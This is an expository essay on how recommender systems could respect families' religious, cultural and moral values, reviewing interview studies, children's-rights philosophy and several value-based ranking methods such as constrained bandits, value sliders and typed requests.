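For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults, but no children, from Muslim families in Bangladesh between May and August 2026. The participants came from all eight of the country's administrative divisions, and the researchers found them through their own contacts, schools, religious institutions and referrals. Seventeen were aged 18 to 24, so many could describe rules they had only recently outgrown.

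Some families steered recommendations by hand. One woman noticed her mother-in-law was watching Islamic clips edited out of context. She now marks such videos "Not interested", subscribes to channels she trusts on the phone and saves better videos there, and has to repeat this every few months. Biswas and colleagues call this practice counter-curation. Other families used filters such as Kahf Guard, an app for Muslims that can block websites, apps and short videos and silence the phone at prayer times. One mother said some content she considered religiously inappropriate still got through, and she could not tell why.

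Family members who shared a religion still argued about what it required. One man objected to his mother travelling to a religious study gathering without a close male relative, and showed her an online video in which a preacher agreed with him. She said the preacher was wrong and still wanted to go. A recommender whose only information was that both were Muslim could not have determined which preacher to show each of them.

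Family members also did not always agree on what their rules had been. One mother recalled letting her daughters go anywhere as long as they told her where. Her youngest daughter recalled that her parents kept her out of school sports because the sun would darken her skin and nobody would marry her, while the boys kept playing. An app that collected this family's rules would probably have recorded the mother's version. Another woman said that limits on technology came "more from family values than religion", so a setting labelled "Islamic" might have enforced rules that are not part of her religion.

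Parents in Pakistan described similar worries to the *Express Tribune*. Tahir (2026) interviewed Sidrah Khan for *The algorithm knows my child*. Khan's seven-year-old daughter watches educational programmes on YouTube and then, for a few minutes, videos of other children showing off their toys. She remembers the toy videos best, and copies their accents and behaviour. Khan uses the dislike button, but similar videos sometimes appear from other YouTube channels. Most of them would pass a safety check, but Khan objects to what they teach her daughter to want.

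American parents drew the same distinction about a different technology. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten parents about an imaginary chatbot that would join in children's games. They showed each parent two storyboards in which a child's conversation with the chatbot became risky. Half the parents opposed the idea outright. All ten raised questions of what Oh and colleagues call appropriateness, and for these parents a safe chatbot could still be inappropriate. One mother does not let her daughter say even "fake curse words". She also wanted the chatbot to play a child, because she did not want her daughter playing with a grown woman. Another parent preferred a responsible adult character, like the presenters of good children's television.

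Nine of the ten had been to graduate school and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000. Even this narrow group could not agree on who the chatbot should pretend to be. Oh and colleagues conclude that no single design will suit every family. Neither study can show how common these views are, but both show why a filter for violence and sex, which nearly all parents want, does not settle most of these disputes.

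### Who should have the last word?

Parents' claim to direct a child's upbringing rests partly on the child's interests. Parents usually know the child best, and unlike a company in another country, they have to live with the results. The claim also rests on the parents' freedom. The political philosopher William Galston argues that people cannot fully live by their convictions if they are not allowed to raise their children according to them. The parents who won their case against the Maryland school board in 2025 made this kind of claim.

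Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that a close relationship between parent and child needs shared stories, rituals and enthusiasms, so parents may take a child to the mosque and tell her why it matters to them. But controlling everything else she sees does little for that closeness, so it needs some other justification. On this view, a father has a stronger claim to watch folk tales with his daughter than to filter what she watches without him.

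Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, made the best-known argument for limiting parents' authority in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". A small child cannot yet exercise adult rights such as choosing a religion or an occupation, but other people can destroy those rights in advance, for instance by denying her the schooling that most occupations require. Feinberg held that adults must keep such rights in trust for her until she can use them. One of his main examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had sided with the parents without hearing from most of the children.

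Nobody can keep every future open for a child. The philosopher Claudia Mills pointed out in 2003 that time spent on one activity is time not spent on others, and that trying a little of everything is itself a particular kind of childhood. A girl who samples six religions for a month each may never learn what it is like to belong to one. Feinberg's argument works better as a reason not to close off important choices than as a reason to offer children as many options as possible.

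The same reasoning also counts against the usual recommender. A system that responds to half an hour of toy videos with more toy videos narrows what a child comes across, and a trustee would not manage her affairs that way. When parents and children disagree, the company cannot assume that it is supporting the child's freedom merely because it shows her what she clicks on.

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives children claims that they hold now, as well as ones for later. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it. It binds governments, and reaches companies and parents only through the laws and policies that governments make. Six of its articles bear on recommendations:

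| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 5 | Governments must respect parents' right to guide a child, in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities" |
| 12 | Children who can form a view may express it on matters that affect them, and adults must give it weight according to age and maturity |
| 13 | Children may seek and receive information and ideas of all kinds, within limits set by law |
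| 14 | Children have freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and parents may direct them in using it as their capacities evolve |
| 17 | Children should have access to material from diverse sources, with regard for the language needs of minorities and protection from harmful material |
| 30 | A child from a minority may not be denied its culture, religion or language |

The convention does not rank these claims. It relies mostly on the phrase "evolving capacities", which implies that parents' control should gradually turn into advice. Many of the Bangladeshi families already did this. One mother placed fewer restrictions on her son at 16 and explained the ones that remained. One father never checked his children's phones, because he thought children under too many restrictions find a way round them.

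### A teenager who has stopped believing

Suppose a 15-year-old in a devout home no longer believes and starts looking for videos by people who have left the faith. Her parents can say that their religion is the most important thing they have to give her, and that strangers trying to build an audience make poor guides in a crisis. Their distrust of the software is also reasonable, because a system that optimizes for engagement may respond to one search by filling her feed with angry videos she did not ask for.

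Feinberg's argument is a reason to protect her access to the material. She will be free to leave in a few years, and to choose well she needs to know that some people leave and how they live afterwards. She also needs to know her own religion from the inside, which her parents can teach her and a feed probably cannot. The argument does not require an app to recommend such videos to a teenager who has shown no interest in them.

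The convention gives her a stronger claim, because articles 13 and 14 apply to her at 15. Her parents may still direct her, but direction that fits a 15-year-old's capacities involves talking to her more than blocking what she reads. Not all governments have accepted this. Bangladesh entered a reservation to the sentence in article 14 that grants children freedom of religion when it ratified the convention in 1990, and several other Muslim-majority countries made similar reservations. An app that relies on the convention here is therefore taking a side, although it is the side most governments have formally taken.

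An app can leave these videos out of her recommendations, show them when she searches for them, and keep that search from influencing what it recommends next. That would respect most of what her parents can reasonably ask for, since they have a good case against a company suggesting such videos but a much weaker one against their daughter looking for them herself. The case for letting parents block searches too is far stronger when the child is nine.

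Keeping her doubts private matters more to her than how the system ranks content. If her parents learn of them from an alert on their phone, she cannot undo the disclosure, and in some families the consequences for her could be serious. The UN committee that monitors the convention advised in 2021 that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. In the Kyrgyzstan audit, sharing a device kept Kyrgyz videos in children's recommendations. Sharing one would be dangerous for this teenager, because her searches could change what appears on the family television.

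### A child who prefers the bigger language

Suppose a seven-year-old's family speaks a minority language at home, but she wants all her cartoons in the majority language. Her parents fear that she will lose the language her grandparents would use to tell her about things that matter. One Bangladeshi grandmother told Biswas and colleagues that her granddaughter could not write Bengali properly, and asked, "How do I pass on my teachings, the knowledge that I received from my ..."

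Here the open future argument supports the parents. The child will learn the majority language at school and from her friends whatever she watches. The home language will be much harder to learn when she is older, and without it she may lose close contact with relatives who speak nothing else. More cartoons in the home language would therefore leave her with more choices as an adult. The argument would count against parents who tried to keep the majority language from her altogether, since she needs it for most kinds of work.

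Article 30 protects her right to use the language, and under article 17, governments should encourage the media to consider children like her. But the right is hers, and she may choose not to exercise it. Her preference for the other cartoons also counts under article 12, though not much at seven. At 14 it should count for more, and by then her parents may have to offer her something in the home language that she likes.

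The parents can get most of what they want if the app moves home-language videos up the list and leaves the others available. The child loses little, since a favourite cartoon might appear fourth instead of first. Blocking the other videos can fail to give parents what they want, as it did for the family in Bishkek whose children switched to English.

The two cases have different answers largely because the first family wants to remove content and the second wants to add it. Religion and language matter less than they seem to. A devout family that asks for more stories about the prophets is much like the family that wants more cartoons in its own language, while a family that blocks everything in the majority language is closer to the parents of the doubting teenager.

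### Learning a parent's rules from examples

A parent who wants to add or remove something has to tell the software what it is, and many parents would struggle to write it down. In 2018 a team from IBM Research, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to learn parents' rules from examples. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a film recommender that did this, and the team's *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018) described its workings and tests more fully.

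The recommender is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options, records the reward and gradually learns which option pays best in which circumstances. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) It works in two phases:

1. Before the child uses the system, a teacher, such as a parent, shows it which recommendations are acceptable and which are not. From these examples and the films' genres, it learns to predict whether the parent would allow a given film.
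2. Once the child starts using it, the system also learns from the child's ratings which films the child likes. It gets no further feedback from the parent.

In the second phase, the system scores each option by combining the two predictions:

score = σ × predicted rating + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

The weight σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the system uses only what it has learned from the parent, and at 1, it uses only the child's ratings. Suppose a ghost film has a predicted rating of 0.9 and a predicted permission of 0.1, while a folk tale has 0.5 and 0.9. If σ is 0.25, the ghost film scores 0.30 and the folk tale 0.80. If σ is 0.75, the ghost film scores 0.70 and the folk tale 0.60. The order changes when σ passes two-thirds. In the demonstration, a slider let parents choose this balance, according to VentureBeat.

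The system uses Thompson sampling, which draws each estimate at random from a range of plausible values instead of using the best estimate. The range is wide when there is little data, so the system sometimes tries an unfamiliar option and learns from the result. This is a sensible way to discover what a child likes. But the system samples its estimates of permission in the same way, so it can recommend a film without good evidence that it is permitted.

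No parents took part in the tests. The team took 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and used software to fill in the ratings that were missing. They gave each user a random age, in proportions taken from the US census, and drew up a table of which genres each age group could see. A film that belonged to any banned genre was banned. The system never saw the table, only examples of what it allowed. After 100,000 randomly chosen examples, it made 50,000 recommendations at each setting of σ, with these average results over five runs:

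| Setting | Forbidden recommendations | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (permission only) | 0 | 0.277 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.222 |
| σ = 0.5 | 212 | 0.193 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,417 | 0.181 |
| σ = 1 (ratings only) | 27,654 | about 0.18 |
| Exact rules, applied as a filter | 0 | 0.229 |

The last column shows how far the system fell short of the best available choice, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. At the 0.25 setting, the system broke no rules and did about as well as one that knew the rules exactly. The examples were spread across 100 users, so the system needed fewer for each user than the total suggests. With only 50 examples per user, few enough films for a determined parent to label, it broke the rules in 0.5 per cent of recommendations at the same setting.

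However, the test was easier than a real family's problem. The system received a film and chose which of the 100 users to offer it to, so it could send a horror film to an adult, but a children's app has to find something for one particular child. The users' ages were also random, so the bans had no connection with what people liked, whereas parents and children quarrel about films that the child wants and the parent forbids.

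The team's other experiment comes closer to that situation, although it concerned doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Balakrishnan and colleagues invented two patient characteristics and prohibited giving the drug to anyone with both, but still rewarded the system for giving those patients the usual dose. Obeying the rule therefore always reduced the system's reward. After 50,000 examples, with σ at 0.25, the system broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions. With as many examples and the same setting, the film recommender made between 7 and 349 errors in 50,000, depending on how it gathered its examples. A balance that works when parent and child mostly agree may fail when they disagree.

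The method can also learn only those distinctions that its description of a film contains. It described films by ten genres, none of which would identify a film that mocks the prophets. Nicholas Mattei, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that explicit rules are easy to define but that "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". That is true, but learning from examples solves the problem only if the data record whatever the parent is reacting to. His colleague Francesca Rossi added that the system judged one recommendation at a time, so it could not limit a sequence of them. Khan's complaint about her daughter's viewing is largely about sequences, since one toy video would hardly matter.

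The child only supplies ratings. She cannot see what her parent has taught the system, question it or explain why she wants the ghost film, and her parent controls the slider. That may be acceptable for a five-year-old, but it does not give a 15-year-old a hearing in the sense of article 12.

### Letting the child negotiate

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave children a larger role in *YouthCare*. They first interviewed 11 pairs of parents and children aged 8 to 15 about online video. The children wanted a say but disliked arguing face to face. One said that such discussions "usually end up going their ways", meaning the parents'.

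YouthCare, the tool the team then built, runs inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A parent or child gives keywords a weight from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like), or forwards videos they consider suitable or unsuitable and lets a language model work out the keywords. A chatbot then helps the two of them to agree on one set of weights:

1. One of them, often the child, proposes a set, and the other suggests changes.
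2. The chatbot lists the conflicts and asks each of them separately for reasons.
3. It passes each person's reasons to the other and asks whether they want to change anything. If neither gives way, it repeats this step.
4. It compares the two updated sets. If they match, the family has an agreement. If they still differ when the rounds run out, the existing set stands.

The tool checks videos against the agreed weights and against general standards, such as film age ratings and Chinese rules on content for minors. It shows the family how well each video matches, and it gives parents a summary of what the child has watched over time. It does not reorder a platform's feed, so the recommendations stay the same.

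Ten parent-child pairs, five of which had taken part in the earlier interviews, tried the tool for 30 to 60 minutes. Eight pairs reached agreement within the ten minutes allowed. Parents rated this part of the tool an average of 4.63 out of 5, and children 4.40. Several participants, especially the younger children, could not give the chatbot a reason for their choices. Some children found the warnings exaggerated, and one parent noticed that the tool marked a video as negative for showing bad behaviour that the video was criticising.

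The tool recorded eight agreements out of ten, but it counts an agreement whenever nobody asks for further changes. A child who gives up is therefore counted the same as one who is persuaded. The children usually made the first proposal and their parents then adjusted it, so the parents often had the last word. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes an equality between parent and child that does not exist. They suggest that the chatbot could act as an adviser to parents and a friend to teenagers. That might make matters worse, because a teenager could confide in the "friend" and then discover that it had forwarded her reasons to her mother.

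YouthCare would suit the family with two languages quite well. The parents could give the home language a weight of 2, the child could give her favourite game the same, and the tool could favour videos about the game in the home language, if any exist. The teenager who has stopped believing could not use it, since she would have to enter her doubts on a list that her parents review. Keywords also describe an outlook poorly. "Religion" with a weight of 2 does not distinguish one preacher from another, and the man in Bangladesh and his mother would both have chosen it.

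### What the platforms' controls can express

Large platforms added many parental controls in late 2026, partly under legal pressure. Instagram introduced an algorithm opt-out for US teenagers as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Pinterest began letting parents limit autoplay, notifications and the amount of AI-generated content in a teenager's recommendations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*). TikTok announced further controls in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*).

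Unlike most parental controls, Pinterest's acts on the ranking itself. But it sorts images by how they were made, so a parent can use it to reduce AI-generated images but not to ask for less showing off. An opt-out from an algorithm is cruder still, because it lets a family refuse the company's ranking without letting them choose their own. A feed without personal ranking may also suit a minority family worse if most posts are in the majority language.

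Other controls give parents information about the child without changing the recommendations. X's first parental controls (Dent, 2026, *X is adding its first-ever parental controls*) let a parent link an account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17 (Slashdot, 2026, *X Adds Its First Parental Controls for Teen Users*). Meta's AI app shows parents which topics their children have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). For most subjects, such as homework or football, that is a sensible compromise between oversight and privacy. But if a teenager is hiding that they have stopped believing, the topic alone can reveal it, so hiding the conversation protects very little. A company could reduce the harm by leaving religious belief, sexuality and abuse at home out of these reports, though some parents would object that these are exactly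 the subjects they want to hear about.

The controls that platforms say they offer may also not work. In *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, Priyadarshini (2026) reports that more than half of the 86 child safety features tested on those platforms were broken, hard to find or missing. So many failed even though companies have strong legal reasons to get safety right, so parents should not expect a subtler setting for moral outlook to work better at first.

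Parents can already apply their own values if they do all the judging themselves. In 2018 YouTube Kids added a setting that limits a child to videos and channels that a parent has approved. A Catholic, a Kyrgyz and an atheist family can each use it to build the collection they want. But someone has to watch the videos first, and the child will never come across a good video that her parents haven't heard of, even though finding such videos is the main purpose of a recommender. Filters such as Kahf Guard spare parents this work by making the religious judgements for them, but they mostly remove things, and families have to trust the people who draw up the lists.

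Age limits, time limits and bans on a few topics are common because every family understands them and a company can apply them without taking sides. To offer a setting for religious or moral outlook, a company would have to decide which outlooks to list and which videos belong to each, and every decision would offend people. It would also have to record children's religion, which could put them at risk in some countries. These are respectable reasons for caution, but as a result parents can more easily tell a platform when a child goes to bed than what they hope the child will grow up to care about.

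Biswas and colleagues propose a more modest approach called "reason-bearing boundaries". Each limit would come with a note of why it exists, what it covers and when the family should reconsider it. The software would not have to determine what Islam requires or evaluate the reason. TikTok took a small step in this direction in 2023, when it let parents block videos by keyword and made the list visible to teenagers by default. A note with reasons would go further, because the child could respond to them. The daughter whose parents kept her off the sports field because "her skin will darken" would have had that reason in writing and a set date to discuss it with them.

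## How can a system learn a person's values and act on them?

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that lets people ask for more tradition and less showing off, which the controls on large platforms do not allow. Their system takes posts that X has already chosen for a person and uses a language model to label each one for the 19 Schwartz values. It then reorders the posts by how much the person wants each value to count. They built it for adults who use X, but the same method could rank cartoons.

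### From a post to a score

The labels come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The team gave it definitions of all 19 values and two posts they had scored by hand. The model receives the text, images and links of each new post. It then returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each value, where 6 means the post expresses the value strongly.

To check the labels, the team compared them with ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model's score differed from the raters' mean by 0.95 points. An individual rater differed from the mean of the other raters by 1.07 points, so the model matched the group slightly better than an individual rater did. This is accurate enough to separate strong examples from weak ones, but an error of almost a point can easily reverse the order of two posts with similar scores. The comparison also doesn't show whether people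 from another culture would have given the same ratings.

The person then sets a weight for each value, using a slider that runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more) in steps of 0.25. The system multiplies each label by its weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × label₁ + weight₂ × label₂ + … + weight₁₉ × label₁₉

The post with the highest total goes first, and tied posts stay in the order X gave them.

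Suppose Amina sets tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and stimulation to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders at 0. Ben wants the opposite, so he sets the same three sliders to −1, −0.5 and 0.5. One post shows a woman baking her grandmother's bread for a sick neighbour, and another shows a man setting off alone across a desert on a motorbike.

| Post | Tradition | Caring | Stimulation | Amina's score | Ben's score |
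|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 + 2 − 0 = 7 | −5 − 2 + 0 = −7 |
| Motorbike | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

Amina sees the bread first and Ben sees the motorbike first. A weather forecast that expresses none of these values scores 0 for both, so it appears between the bread and the motorbike.

A post that contradicts a value also scores 0. A post that mocks a religious custom gets the same 0 for tradition as the weather forecast, so Amina cannot use the tradition slider to rank it below the forecast. This is a serious problem for a devout family, because mockery may offend them more than a post unrelated to tradition. A scale from −6 to 6 would fix this by giving negative scores to posts that contradict a value.

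Adding up the values also means that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With tradition weighted at 1 and personal security at 0.25, four points of security count as much as one point of tradition. Users also cannot set conditions with the sliders, such as wanting posts about caring only when the subject is politics.

### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

In March 2025, 141 adults in the United States installed a browser extension that collected about 270 posts at a time from their own X feeds. They filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire, and the team took each person's four highest-rated values, skipping any value that did not appear in the posts. In each of four rounds, the system ranked the posts by one of these values alone. Participants saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 in X's order, without being told which was which,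 and were asked which feed contained more content reflecting the value. They chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Some values were much easier to spot than others. Participants were right in 90 per cent of trials for caring and 82 per cent for tradition, but only 62 per cent for self-direction of action. For conformity between persons, which means not upsetting others, they were right in 47 per cent, no better than chance. The result for tradition comes from only 17 of the 564 trials, because the team tested few participants on that value.

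In a second experiment that July, 250 American adults set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19, and watch the feed change. Then, in four rounds with new posts, they tried to pick the feed that followed their settings. People who had changed one slider succeeded in 72.6 per cent of trials, compared with 61.5 per cent for people who had changed more than one. That comparison was exploratory. In their main analysis, the team found no statistically significant steady decline in success with each extra slider.

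Someone who cannot tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time, so these rates overstate how often people recognised their own feed. On the simple assumption that people either recognised the feed or guessed, a success rate of 76.1 per cent means that they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials, and a rate of 72.6 per cent means 45 per cent. For people who had set several values, the rate of 61.5 per cent means only 23 per cent.

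The task may also have been easier than it seems. Ranking by values tends to lift posts that express values over posts that express hardly any, so a participant could have picked the right feed because it looked more earnest. The team repeated part of the second experiment with randomly ordered posts in place of X's ranking and got similar results, but this does not rule out that explanation. A harder test would ask participants to distinguish their own feed from one ranked by somebody else's values.

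### What people asked for

Forty-seven of the participants could move all 19 sliders. Their settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at an average of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was positive for 94 per cent of them, so the link is real. But the questionnaire accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in a typical person's settings (0.39 squared). Some of the rest is probably noise. Some may arise because people can reasonably hold a value without wanting to read about it. Someone can care about wealth, for example, and not want to look at other people's cars. A recommender should therefore ask people what they want to see rather than infer it from what they value in life.

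The team also measured which values appeared most in feeds ranked by X's own algorithm. They added up the labels for each value across a feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. Pleasure scored highest, at 8.9, followed by novelty at 7.1. Values that concern oneself averaged 4.1, compared with 1.6 for values that concern other people. This fits the common complaint that ranking by engagement favours short-term, individual rewards. But the team had no sample of the posts that X left out, so part of the emphasis may come from what people post rather than how X ranks it. Pleasure and novelty are also two of the three values on which GPT-4o matched the raters slightly less well than an individual person did.

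Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orders are unrelated, to compare X's order with the order people had asked for. The average was 0.06. They conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, which goes a little too far. Their ranking ignored engagement except to break ties, and X had already screened every post, so a figure near zero is roughly what one would expect. The result does show that following people's sliders would change their feeds a great deal.

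On the same measure, the biggest increases in the new feeds were in self-transcendence, which includes caring and tolerance (up 4.5), and openness to change (up 3.8). Conservation, which includes tradition, rose by 1.3. Everyone in both experiments lived in the United States, and families in Bishkek or rural Bangladesh might well have moved the sliders differently.

Even if people recognise a feed, it may not serve them better. Each person used the system in a single session, and nobody measured whether they would have kept it or been glad of it a month later. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes the kind of trial that could measure this. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 social media users to one of five new rankings or to the platform's own. They recorded what people saw and did, and surveyed their political attitudes more than once. But the researchers chose the rankings,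 four of which aimed to reduce political polarisation, so the trial does not show what happens when people choose values for themselves.

### A longer list of values

Nineteen values may not cover everything people have in mind. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers 78. The group, which shares several members with the team behind the 19 sliders, started with 145 values from six published lists. Three lists came from psychology and three from research on online services, including the list of about 30 that Stray and colleagues drew up for recommenders. The group removed values that nobody could judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, which left 111. They then labelled posts from 100 users' feeds and merged values that tended to appear in the same posts.

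Merging keeps the list manageable, but two values can appear together on X without meaning the same thing. If most posts that express piety also express patriotism, the procedure would merge them, and a devout pacifist could not ask for piety without patriotism.

Alexandria is a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as they use it. It works much like the 19 sliders, except that its labels run only from 0 to 2. Collecting and reordering about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds. In a check of 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81.2 per cent of the time about whether a value was present.

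In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to just one of the six lists. Several had not thought about their feeds in terms of values before. One saw "obedient" in the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, which promote traditional roles for women, and decided they were "not for me".

The researchers then gave 257 people ten minutes with either the full library of 78 values or one of the shorter lists. People with the full library put less weight on some broad values. The average weight on equality, for example, was 0.50 with a short list and 0.07 with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced equality with more specific values, such as tolerance. That may be right, but people with the full library also had less time for each value, which would lower the averages without making anyone's choices more precise.

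About 43 per cent of the people with the full library pushed down collectivism, and 41 per cent pushed down adherence to norms. Many devout families would want the reverse. This is a good reason to let people set their own weights, and to be wary of building a worldwide default from the choices of American users.

The full library of 78 values still had gaps. When the researchers asked people given a short list what was missing, about two-thirds of the 84 relevant answers named something in the library. The library had no match for several others, including "queerness" and "cultural values".

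### Asking in plain language

A parent who wants funny stories about village life that never laugh at old people will not find a slider for it. The method that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose would let the parent type the request. It keeps the ordinary engagement score and adds a second term:

score = engagement score + weight × match with the request

In the children's app described at the start, the prank cartoon had an engagement score of 0.90 and the folk tale 0.70. Suppose a parent asks for "stories like the ones my grandmother told", and the cartoon gets a match score of 0.1 and the folk tale 0.9. Multiplying the match scores by a weight of 0.5 and adding them to the engagement scores gives the cartoon 0.95 and the folk tale 1.15. The request has the same effect as the tradition bonus, but the parent decides what kind of story gets the higher score. The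 company would normally set the weight, although Carroll and colleagues note that it could let users do so. In their tests, they combined each film's position in the two rankings instead of its raw scores, because this worked better.

A large service would need too much computing to have a language model compare every item in its catalogue with every request. Carroll and colleagues therefore used one model to write requests that film viewers might make and another, Llama 3.1, to judge how well particular films matched them. They used 220,000 of these judgements to train a faster system that gives each request and each film a list of numbers and estimates the match from the two lists, much as collaborative filtering does for users and items. The service can calculate the films' numbers in advance, so a new request takes very little computing.

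Speed matters here because it lets the request influence both the first rough cut of the catalogue and the final order. A folk tale that would otherwise have been left out can now reach the shortlist. The sliders cannot do this because they only reorder what the platform has already picked.

The drawback is that the results depend on how a language model interprets the parent's words. If a family asks for "respectful" stories, the system uses Llama's interpretation of "respectful", and the family sees only the resulting list. And because the method is still a weighted sum, the service can reliably enforce a ban, such as "never show war films", only by adding a filter.

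Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, spent eight minutes with the method and eight minutes with only genre and decade filters. On a seven-point scale, they rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 with typed requests and 3.2 without them. Their satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7, compared with 4.9. They did not report significantly more effort with typed requests, and they marked about the same share of films as interesting either way. One participant left her request vague on purpose, saying she didn't want "to just be given exactly what I want".

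Filters for genre and decade are a weak baseline, however, and people who rate films as a hobby are probably better than most at describing what they like. The study covered only films, most of them well known, so they probably appeared in Llama's training text. The task would be harder with less familiar material, such as a new cartoon in Kyrgyz.

### Inferring values from what people write

If a system could work out people's values from what they have already written, they would not have to do anything. Doting, whose Goodreads study found only a weak match between readers' values and their recommendations, also tested whether adding a profile of each reader's values would improve the match. The profile came from the same count of value words in each reader's reviews. Doting gave it to four standard recommenders and measured the rank correlation again. Accuracy here means how high the recommenders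 placed books that the reader later rated well.

| Recommender | Match without profile | Match with profile | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN (finds similar readers) | 0.27 | 0.33 | −46% |
| BPRMF (a short list of numbers per reader and book) | 0.34 | 0.35 | −1% |
| SASRec (uses the order in which people read) | 0.29 | 0.33 | −30% |
| DeepFM (neural network that accepts extra data) | 0.13 | 0.13 | −44% |

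Adding the profile improved BPRMF by 5 per cent when Doting trained the versions with and without it for 70 rounds each. An initial comparison had shown a 31 per cent gain, but the version with the profile had trained for 70 rounds and the other for only 20. The profiles also narrowed what two of the recommenders offered. The share of books that UserKNN recommended to at least one person fell from 58 to 39 per cent, and SASRec's share fell from 89 to 48 per cent.

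The small gain in matching doesn't justify the large loss of accuracy, and even the gain is uncertain. Doting measured the gain with the same word counts that produced the profiles, so some of it may reflect quirks of the dictionary. Earlier research found that the dictionary's scores agree moderately with people's own answers for seven of the ten values, but not for security, conformity or power. Security and conformity lie next to tradition on the circle and matter a great deal in many religious homes. The profiles also need plenty of text. In a preliminary test on poetry reviews, a person's scores in one year hardly predicted their scores in another, and the scores became reasonably stable only for people who wrote at least four reviews a year.

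A language model would probably do better than a word count, but a more accurate profile is also a greater threat to privacy. It could expose a teenager who is hiding that she has stopped believing, for example. Doting warns that a company can profile people's values without their knowledge and use the results to manipulate them.

### What each method asks of people

| Method | Effort | Privacy | What a person can express |
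|---|---|---|---|
| 19 sliders | A few minutes, and some unfamiliar terms to learn | The person chooses and can see every weight | Broad values, without conditions |
| 78 values | A longer list to search | The weights are visible, but the extension sends posts from the feed to the researchers' server | More specific values, as well as qualities such as humour |
| Typed request | A sentence or two, if the person knows what to ask for | The wording may reveal beliefs or family circumstances | Almost anything about a single item, but not the mix of a whole feed |
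| Inference from writing | None | The person may not know that a profile exists | Nothing directly |

The four methods are hard to rank by accuracy because each team measured something different. Their tests included recognising a feed, agreeing with raters about a post and predicting which book someone will like. No study has tried all four methods on the same people.

Typed requests seem the most promising for families because a parent can describe a particular objection without using a psychologist's vocabulary. However, the parent cannot see how the system has interpreted the request. A service could turn the request into a few visible weights and show examples of what would move up or down, so that the parent could correct a misunderstanding before the child sees the results. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest natural language and examples as ways to improve on their sliders.

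### When behaviour contradicts stated values

A father might set tradition to 1 and then watch motorbike videos for an hour. Researchers call the setting his stated preference and the viewing his revealed preference. A system that has recorded both needs a rule for weighting them.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this kind of conflict in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. One participant said liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

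The researchers left out people who showed no such gap, so the study cannot show how common it is. Their test was also lenient, since a person counted as having a gap if they engaged with a type of unreliable news to which they had given one coin or less, and an even split of ten coins among eight posts would give each only 1.25. Some people may also have spent their coins on whatever sounded respectable. To reduce the pressure to sound respectable, Kim and colleagues had participants design a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. This shows what young adults think a good feed looks like, but not whether they would read it.

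There is a reasonable case for learning from people's behaviour. Their answers about what they want can flatter them or be out of date, and nobody can say in advance how they feel about thousands of videos. Carroll and colleagues keep the engagement score in their formula because people will state only a small part of what they want.

But people can click only on what the system offers, and they often do so when they are tired or merely curious. A child who watches Russian cartoons because they appear first has not decided against Kyrgyz. Mistakes are also harder to correct when the system infers values from behaviour. If it follows a stated value that the father no longer holds, his feed becomes dull and he can move the slider back. If it follows his clicks instead, he notices only that the feed has drifted, and may not know what to change.

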